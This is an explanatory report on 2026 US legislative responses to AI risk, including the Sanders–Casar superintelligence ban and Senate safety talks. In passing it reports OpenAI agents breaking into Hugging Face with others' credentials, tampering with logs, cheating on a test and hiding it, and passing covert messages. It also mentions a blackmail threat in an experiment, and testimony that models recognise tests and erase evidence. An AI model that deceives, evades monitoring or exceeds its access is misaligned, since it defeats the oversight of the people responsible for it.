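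### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to publish guidance on how organisations can find the AI agents on their networks, check who built them, monitor them and cut off their access.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the guidance would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would push federal contractors to follow it when they bid for new work. Federal agencies would have to apply it. The government could not order anyone to shut down a model, and whoever ran the network would keep the power to remove an agent.

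The two bills also use "rogue" differently. For Lieu and Moran, a rogue system is one that acts against its developer's intentions. The announcement of the other bill, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), is mostly about agents that employees or suppliers have installed without telling the organisation, and these may be doing what their developers intended. An inventory of such agents would not have listed OpenAI's agents, which entered Hugging Face with other people's credentials.

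Parts of the guidance could still have helped in July. The standards would cover tamper-proof records of what agents do, and OpenAI's agents had tried to interfere with logs. The standards would also cover real-time detection of agents that exceed their limits, which OpenAI could have used in its test. But OpenAI already had monitoring software and chose not to run it during the test, and a voluntary standard would not have required it to.

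Gottheimer and Lawler's bill won support from companies that had not publicly backed the kill switch, including Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Each has a commercial interest in the bill. Infoblox, for example, sells security services built on the domain name system, the internet's address book, and its statement praised the bill for promoting standards that use that system.

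## September 2026: the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence, and who supports prohibition

Before September 2026, apparently no member of Congress had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bills on testing and shutdown left companies free to build it, and Sanders's data centre moratorium would only have slowed them down. Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on September 3 and released the text on September 23. In between, they changed its definition of what would be illegal.

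### The announcement of September 3

The sponsors first issued a press release and a short summary. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, described "forthcoming legislation" that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Gottheimer and Lawler put forward their Stop Rogue AI Act on the same day, Common Dreams reported.

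The sponsors based much of their argument on the July attack on Hugging Face. They quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent each other, including "We should obey collective", and pointed to similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. They also wanted to hold the companies to their promises. In 2025, Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if the technology advanced beyond their ability to run it safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023.

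Sanders and Casar complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back this up. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after the attack, which is at least a partial exception. Still, each company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, and a company with rivals close behind has an obvious reason to decide that they are.

OpenAI released a new model, Astra, that same Thursday. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill counted a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, but their press release referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". If Brockman was right, the summary's wording would have banned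 Astra on release, while the press release's wording might not have.

Neither document defined "advanced AI". One post on X, with more than 300,000 views, wrongly claimed that the bill would pause all AI development in the United States. However, the summary did not make clear how much development the bill would still allow.

### The text of September 23

Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would ban building or deploying any system that meets either of two tests. A system meets the performance test if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It meets the disempowerment test if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

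| | Summary of September 3 | Text of September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance test | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks |
| Disempowerment test | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| AI that the pause covers | "Advanced" AI, with no definition | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more |
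| What ends the pause | The regulator is running and has clear rules | The new department has its full staff and has set clear rules |

A machine that only equals people no longer meets the performance test, so the ban would not automatically cover artificial general intelligence. In practice, this may let developers go only slightly further, because a company with a model as good as people at most things is probably one version away from a model that is better than people, which would be illegal.

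The test also remains broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, since a system could be worse than people in almost half of all domains and still be banned.

### Would Astra be illegal?

Under the bill, a chess program would clearly be legal, and a machine that outdid the best experts in every field would clearly be illegal. Astra falls somewhere between, and a court would have to settle several questions before it could decide whether the bill bans it.

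A court would first need to know which humans to compare Astra with. A frontier model is much better than an average adult at translating, writing software and answering medical questions, and probably at most other work that people do on a screen. Under that standard, a prosecutor could argue that even GPT-4, which passed the bar exam in 2023, qualifies as superintelligence. If the comparison were with the best specialists, the result would vary by field. Sanders has described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which suggests that he means the higher standard, but a judge would go by the statute.

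Applying "most domains or tasks" also requires a list to count from, and no agreed list exists. A list of university subjects would favor a language model, while a list of occupations would include nursing and carpentry, where only part of the work is cognitive. The word "or" adds a complication, since Astra could exceed people at most tasks, because so many are small, without exceeding them in most domains. Results could also vary with the length of a task, with Astra doing better than a programmer on an hour's work but worse on a month's.

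The department could in theory publish a list of tests and passing scores. But since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges to interpret unclear laws themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so Congress would be wise to give the department explicit power to define the terms.

A prosecution over Astra under the disempowerment test would fail today, because nobody has published evidence that it could overthrow humanity. Even if a stronger model could, this would be hard to prove, because no one can run the experiment. Testers could give the model smaller challenges, such as taking over a simulated company, but experts would disagree about how far the results generalise.

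It is also unclear whether a system's ability includes its access to money and machines, which Narayanan and Kapoor stressed. The same model might pass the test when connected to thousands of servers and fail it on an isolated computer. If training the model is enough to break the law, the government has to predict what the model could do with access it has never had. If only connecting it breaks the law, the ban doesn't apply until after the model has been built.

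In the September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar gave "overthrowing or undermining" the American government as examples of disempowerment. Undermining a government is a much lower threshold than destroying humanity, and a system that ran an effective disinformation campaign might meet it.

### Precursor characteristics

The bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent but show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

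Accounts differ on what would happen to such a system. Roll Call reported that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems. Stan described self-modification, at least, as a warning sign for regulators. The September 3 summary suggests something in between, since the agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands and unauthorised cyberattacks. On that reading, a developer would have to retrain the model until the trait was gone, and would lose the model only if retraining failed.

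It matters which account is right, because current models already have some of these traits. OpenAI's agents disguised their cheating in July, and some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in an Anthropic experiment. If the ability to deceive a human is enough to make a model illegal, the bill would probably ban every leading chatbot.

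Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) centred its attack on this point in November, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That is fair as far as the precursors go. Sanders and Casar said in September that AI had escaped its developers' control and that people had used it to create new viruses, so they can hardly claim that the precursors exist only in future AI. They might answer that the bill is meant to cover current products, because one that helps people design viruses shouldn't be on sale until somebody has fixed it. But that is an argument for regulating present-day AI, and such regulation has to distinguish degrees of help, since even a chemistry textbook gives a weapon designer some. The bill would be easier to defend if it specified how much deception or help is too much, and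 made removal the ordinary remedy.

### The pause, and what would end it

The pause would take effect immediately, whatever the courts decided about the ban. It covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the same threshold the European Union uses to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice that many, so companies would have to stop work on models of its size as well as on anything more powerful. The pause would also stop a small company from training a model weaker than those already on the market, although Sanders has presented the measure as a halt to "increasingly powerful AI".

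Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The threshold supports this, since most of the AI in hospitals, banks and factories took far less computing power to train. It is less clear how much work a company could do on a large model it has already released. If fixing a security flaw requires more training, a strict pause could forbid the fix, which presumably neither sponsor intended.

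The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Both conditions are vague, and it is unclear who would certify that they had been met. The last new cabinet department, Homeland Security, opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. The new department would have to hire scarce specialists away from the companies subject to the pause. Writing major federal rules alone often takes more than a year.

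A president who disliked regulation could normally cripple an agency by refusing to nominate a secretary or hire staff, but here that would prolong the pause. The industry would therefore have strong reason to lobby for a working regulator as soon as possible. It would also have reason to lobby for weak rules, since ending the pause requires clear rules but apparently not strict ones. An administration that wanted AI to advance quickly could fill the posts, issue a short and permissive rulebook, and let work resume.

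### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reported. These three requirements are far stricter than the Hawley–Blumenthal programme. An expert board would give the department scientific and technical advice.

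The department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". Officials would know from the development plans that a training run was coming, which partly addresses MIRI's criticism of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. But a developer cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do, so the department would be approving plans based on predictions, and would have to check those predictions once training was under way.

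Some opponents of the ban support the idea of an agency. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for one in 2023, and Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, still thought the country "certainly" needed one, though he opposed the bill.

### Prison, dissolution and destruction

A person who violated or tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compared this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although federal law can punish that crime with life in prison. The comparison is also doubtful because someone who builds a nuclear weapon knows what it is, whereas a team might learn only after training that its model exceeds people in most domains.

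Unclear definitions matter more in a criminal law than in a rule about paperwork. American courts can strike down a criminal statute so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and the performance test could be challenged on those grounds. The pause is much less vulnerable, since an engineer can count operations before starting. Prosecutors would also have a stronger case against a company that had announced it was trying to build superintelligence, as several have, than against one whose model turned out better than expected.

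Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The phrase has no single legal meaning, but it usually means dissolving a company or revoking its right to do business. States charter almost all American companies, so the new federal charter for AI developers would give the federal government a charter it could revoke. Losing it would come close to putting OpenAI or Anthropic out of business, while Google or Meta could keep selling advertisements unless the penalty applied to the whole corporation.

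The bill would also have the agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. For a model on its developer's servers, this would mean deleting the weights and every backup, with officials checking that no copy remained. A system that met the disempowerment test might be hard to delete, so the pause and the monitoring would have to work first for the law to protect anyone from it. Destruction is more plausible for a system that meets only the performance test or that the department catches early.

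### China and the rest of the world

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements a goal of American policy and require the AI Department and the State Department to pursue them. Sanders and Casar also mentioned export controls and coordination with allies. Nothing they published makes the American pause depend on the outcome of these efforts, so companies in the United States would have to stop on the first day whether or not Chinese companies did.

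Xi Jinping, China's president, was in Washington on a state visit that week, and Sanders used the visit to urge Trump to negotiate with Xi on limits to AI, including a ban on superintelligence. Trump had just told the United Nations that America was far ahead of China and would stay there. Even if Congress orders departments to seek a treaty, it can't make a president want one.

Researchers had already drafted an agreement of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and track chips to verify compliance. Scher and his co-authors believed that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also wrote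 that the political will did not yet exist. The draft therefore helps Sanders answer the claim that a global ban is technically impossible, but not the claim that governments won't adopt one.

When reporters raised voluntary commitments, Casar replied that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good answer to a company that wants no binding rules, but not to people who accept binding rules and fear that China would ignore them. They need to know how long America could stay ahead if it stopped advancing. This matters less to people who expect a superintelligence to escape whoever builds it. Neither the bill nor Beall's testimony in June 2025 settles the disagreement between these two groups.

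### Lost benefits and the case against permanence

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation criticized the bill within hours of the announcement. Its former president had told the April roundtable that AI would not kill everyone. In a statement from ITIF (2026), its current president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families at a time when politicians were promising affordability.

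Casar said he too was excited about "medical breakthroughs". Part of the disagreement is about which systems would produce them. A model that specialises in predicting protein folding would be legal under the performance test, and so would a general model that had gone through approval. If the best route to a cure for Alzheimer's is a machine that is better than people at most things, the ban would harm patients. Sanders and Casar think the danger is large enough to justify that harm. In the statement, Castro does not seriously weigh the chance of catastrophe against the cures, and the sponsors give no estimate of the benefits that would be lost under a ban.

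Marcus objected more narrowly that a permanent ban by one country went too far. He could see arguments for and against a temporary pause, perhaps even one lasting years, until people had better ideas about regulation and about aligning AI with human aims. He wrote this on September 3, before the sponsors dropped "match" from the definition, but the ban remained permanent in the final text.

The importance of the ban's permanence is debatable. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but a minority of senators could usually block repeal, even long after most scientists thought it unnecessary to keep the ban. Sanders could have compromised with Marcus by adding a procedure for lifting it given strong evidence that people could control a superintelligent system. The counterargument is that companies would then spend money on producing that evidence, as drug companies do, and would have a stronger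 incentive to cut corners than with any drug.

Even sympathetic groups hesitated to back the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". In his statement, he did not specify what that approach would be. Earlier in the month he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi to end the competition, so his caution does not come from a belief that the risk is small.

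### Support from inside the AI companies

Several employees of AI developers and a number of outside experts endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) named two of the employees. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

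Their statements have some value because they go against the speakers' career interests. They are a weaker guide to opinion inside the companies, since employees who disagreed had no reason to write to Sanders. Scholz said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is compatible with lifting it one day.

No company joined them. ABC News reported that Amodei, Altman and Musk were all asking for more government oversight by then, which put them at odds with Trump. Asking for oversight is a much weaker position than asking the government to outlaw a product that their own companies are trying to build.

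### Which members have endorsed prohibition

Two members of Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, are clearly on record supporting a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios called Casar a cosponsor, but a representative can't cosponsor a senator's bill, so he is better described as its lead sponsor in the House. Roll Call named no one else when the two men unveiled the text. By early December, no further cosponsor was publicly known, and no Republican had publicly backed the bill.

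The short list is more striking because Casar chairs the Progressive Caucus, whose roughly one hundred members evidently did not join him in backing the bill. The absence of cosponsors in September proves little, since sponsors sometimes gather names after unveiling a bill. Their absence in December was somewhat stronger evidence of weak support, though the election had taken up much of the time in between. ABC News thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and members may have seen no benefit in endorsing prison terms in a bill that would lapse in January.

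According to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026), progressives also wanted the ban to become a priority for Democrats who might run for president in 2028, and Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". Several possible candidates released plans for AI that month, though the measures from Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California were not bans. Moore proposed regulation, and Newsom sped up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

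Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. This seems right for sitting members of Congress, but others in American politics had come close. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Bannon is a former White House adviser to Trump but has never held elected office.

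The Statement is less demanding than the bill. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Such a ban is a pause, even if it lasts decades, so Marcus's complaint about permanence would not apply to it. No sitting member of Congress is publicly known to have signed the Statement. But Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez quoted it in the findings of their data centre bill in March 2026, so Sanders had shown sympathy for the idea six months before he proposed the ban.

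Ocasio-Cortez has backed a pause. In March she wanted to stop data centre expansion "until we have a framework", in words published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Counting her or the bill's House cosponsors as supporters of prohibition would overstate what they signed. It would also overstate the position of the members who have warned most vividly about superintelligence.

| Member | What they have backed | Permanent ban on superintelligence? |
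|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) | The ban, a pause on advanced AI, and the data centre moratorium | Yes |
| Greg Casar (D-Texas) | The ban and a pause on advanced AI | Yes |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D-New York) | The data centre moratorium | No |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Illinois) | No release of artificial general intelligence until people know it is safe | No |
| Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | A government power to order a shutdown | No |
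| Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) | Compulsory testing | No |
| Ro Khanna (D-California) | An agreement with China on inspections and safety standards | No |

Khanna called for "basic inspections and safety standards" on the day Sanders and Casar released their bill. He was by then the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with China. He did not ask for a ban, though inspectors would also be useful for enforcing one.

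## September 2026: the Senate talks, the blocked bill and the "Rogue AI" hearing

The week after Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. One reason he gave, according to Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), was that AI developers themselves "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone by 2030. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with similar fears. By September 9, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) was reporting criticism of Congress for ignoring such warnings.

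Coxon gave up his job, so his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing. But he was describing what AI researchers fear, and sincere fears can be mistaken.

That weekend the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell worldwide on Monday, September 14. Senators from both parties had already sent OpenAI separate demands for information about the Hugging Face attack, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

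The Republican leadership was unmoved. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought the talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported him saying that the companies could "self-police" and were free to slow down, but that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. His argument overlooks that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, just as he feared America would. Congress cannot bind China, but it can bind every American company at once, so that none has to slow down alone.

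Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In a post that Solender cited, he also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Trump meant this as a reason not to believe them, but companies are more credible when they ask for rules that would cost them money than when they ask for rules that would make them richer. A sceptic could still argue that the largest companies can afford rules that would ruin smaller competitors.

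Some Republican senators disagreed with the president. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to put some of them into law. But several Republican senators told Roll Call that they and their colleagues had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15.

### The Commerce Committee talks

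John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader, was already negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and these talks had the best chance of producing a law. Thune decides what the Senate votes on and Cruz's committee would handle the bill, so a bill that all three supported could have moved quickly. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce one as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

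The three senators had published no text. Most of what is known about the draft comes from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters and stressed that everything was still open. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), the draft would have given developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, and could have sent government auditors to test its products.

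Much would have depended on the word "reasonable", whose meaning Reuters could not determine. When someone sues a carmaker, a court can compare the car with established engineering practice, but no such practice exists for keeping AI agents under control. A judge might have had to consider what other leading developers do, and three of them had had the same kind of accident within months.

The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, with a role for the federal courts. They had not settled how much power officials would have. If officials could block a release without going to court first, the model would stay off the market while the company sued. If they had to convince a judge first, the company might release the model before the judge ruled, and nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

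It is unclear whether the bill would have covered loss of control. Cruz wrote that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and one aide gave the example of somebody using AI to design such weapons. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee, wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could enable serious cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons. These are all harms that people might cause with AI. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models", which could include a system that nobody can shut down. The agents' July attack had helped create the pressure for a law, but the law might have done little to address agents acting on their own.

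### Why the talks stalled

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

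The other obstacle was preemption, because the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Cruz wanted this, but Cantwell opposed it if the federal standard was too weak. Her opposition mattered because Klobuchar alone could not bring enough Democrats to reach 60 votes. In the House, a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked it because it would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

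Congress also had little time. The House planned to meet for one week before the November election and the Senate for three. Cruz had cancelled a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. Trump had also suggested that he would not sign new rules, so a Republican who made concessions to Democrats might have angered the president and still ended up without a law.

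On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was "frustrated" that any markup would now have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

### Two attempts to go around the committee

Hawley and Blumenthal had tried a faster route. In a letter that became public on September 15, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, their testing bill from September 2025. Solender's report links to the text of that bill. A floor vote would have bypassed Cruz's committee, where the bill had been waiting for almost a year.

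The two senators wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had left no doubt about the damage such agents could do, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley was milder in conversation, saying he was glad the administration already did some informal testing and wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue. The letter makes a good case for giving the government its own information about frontier models, but a weaker one for this bill, which does not require companies to report incidents like the one in July.

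John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent on September 16 for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch". Companies would control the switch, whereas under Lieu and Moran's bill the government could order them to use it. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought any larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and unlikely soon after it. His version would have changed little in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents and did so once it noticed what they were doing.

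### Sanders's private briefing

Also on September 16, Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. The scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. They were due to speak for an hour, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). Sanders told Axios beforehand that the briefing would be about the "extraordinary dangers" of AI.

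No list of the senators who came appears to be public, so it is impossible to tell whether Sanders reached sceptical Republicans or mainly colleagues who already agreed with him. A few days later, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported that Tegmark believed lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously. But Tegmark is not a neutral judge of how it went, since he was one of the speakers and has campaigned on the subject for years.

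Tegmark said he wanted an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a new drug, so he was describing licensing. Licensing is less strict than the prohibition his institute's Statement on Superintelligence had called for in 2025, but the two are compatible, because a regulator that required proof of safety would have to reject a superintelligence until someone proved it safe.

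### The AI Safety Board bill

On September 29, the day Cruz and Klobuchar's standstill became public, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill so new that it had no number. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

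Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it. After a safety or security incident, they would have 30 days to tell the board, or 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

The bill falls between an evaluation requirement and licensing. Roll Call did not report any general power for the board to refuse a model, but a company presumably could not release one that broke an enforceable standard. How strict the law was would therefore depend on standards the board had yet to write.

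The 45-day rule would have missed most of what happened in July. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the agents, so there would have been no release date to count back from. The reporting rule would have been more useful, though not for the main attack, which OpenAI disclosed the day after it linked its agents to the breach. Stan reported that the same agents had hijacked a German wiki for two months, and in September six research groups said the agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites to pass messages. The reporting rule might have revealed those cases sooner, if OpenAI knew about them.

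Warner said his bill was as "pared down as possible". Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said the bill could be part of an approach "that will help us maintain control". He was one of the few senators that day to describe the problem as one of control.

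Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety, but that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also said federal standards had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

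The complaint about haste is fair, because Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator without a hearing or a committee vote. But Cruz had held his own talks in private and had produced no text to debate. Democrats had good reason to think that a slower, open process was not available that month, and Warner's request at least made Cruz object in public.

Cruz's complaint about excessive authority is harder to accept, because the draft he was negotiating would have let the government block a model's release and may have gone further than Warner's bill on that point. The main difference was that Cruz wanted judges to have a say in the decision and states to give up some of their laws in exchange. Judges would protect companies from an official who wanted to punish a political enemy, but few of them know much about AI, and a court case can easily take longer than 45 days.

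Cruz did not speak for every Republican. In that day's *Washington Post*, Hawley called for mandatory testing before release on national security grounds.

### The White House Accord

On the same day, Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with technology executives including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Trump and the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Roll Call reported on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which appears to be the same document. The accord's principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Johnson said it provided for "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review".

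A reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves. "Because they're outstanding people," he said. The document, however, said that "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually.

The commitments became more specific in December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors are due to be in place a month before there are common standards to audit against.

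| | Draft in the Commerce talks | Warner's bill | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, if enacted | Binding, if enacted | Voluntary |
| Who checks the company | The Commerce Secretary, with government auditors | A new board in the Commerce Department | The company's safety team and the auditors it hires |
| Before release | The government could block an unsafe model, with a role for the courts | The board gets access at least 45 days ahead | Internal and external review |
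| State AI laws | Overrides those on certain risks | No override reported | No effect |

One clear advantage of the Accord over both bills was that it was already in place. Outside auditors can find real faults, and a company that has promised in front of the president to hire them will find it awkward not to. But an auditor who depends on the client for fees has a reason to be lenient, as accounting scandals have shown, and nobody can force a company to act on a bad report. The Accord also made it easier for Johnson to put off legislation. After the lunch he promised only that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate". Schatz thought the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

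### The hearing of September 30

The next day, Hawley chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He held it in a Homeland Security subcommittee that otherwise deals with disasters, the District of Columbia and the census. The hearing let him make his case publicly, but he could not use it to advance S. 2938, which was still with Cruz's committee. Hawley said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

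With Altman absent, senators had to rely on outsiders for an account of the attack. Chris Painter of METR knew the most, and gave figures for the number of agents and messages. Liu reported that Painter also called the break-in "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal, by which he apparently meant the agents' long effort to cheat on their test and hide it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts AI progress, told the senators that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped. Kim also worried that companies might never disclose many of their incidents.

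Kokotajlo gave the Senate its fullest argument from any witness that year for how such incidents could lead to a permanent loss of control. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to superintelligence by automating their own research, and that AI already writes almost all their code. He gave them about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the AI systems' own explanations to know what was going on. He expected future groups of agents to be hundreds of times larger than the one in July.

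He then explained why people might not notice that such systems had the wrong aims. Models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour during a test will soon reveal little about how they behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Models that are very good at hacking may also be able to erase the evidence. He said the agents in July had gone through some alignment training and had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

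If Kokotajlo is right about the first point, it weakens every bill that relies on testing, including Hawley's. A test could still show that a model can help build a weapon, unless the model deliberately did badly, but it would be much worse at showing whether the model would obey its operators after release. This problem does not depend on his timetable, which is a personal guess. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, said that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people in pursuit of other goals. He wanted independent evaluations throughout a model's development, close monitoring, and an effort to keep models' reasoning readable. Together, these would catch more than a single test before release.

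Kokotajlo made two recommendations. One was much greater transparency. The other was to move computing power away from the automation of AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. Some simple arithmetic shows what the cut would achieve:

50% ÷ 10% = a fivefold reduction in research computing

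OpenAI's total computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year. If that continued and the share stayed at 10%, the company would be back at its old amount of research computing after about 14 months. The government could extend this delay by continuing to lower the share or by also limiting the total. The delay could be valuable if safety researchers used it well, and Kokotajlo wanted some of the freed computing power to go to them.

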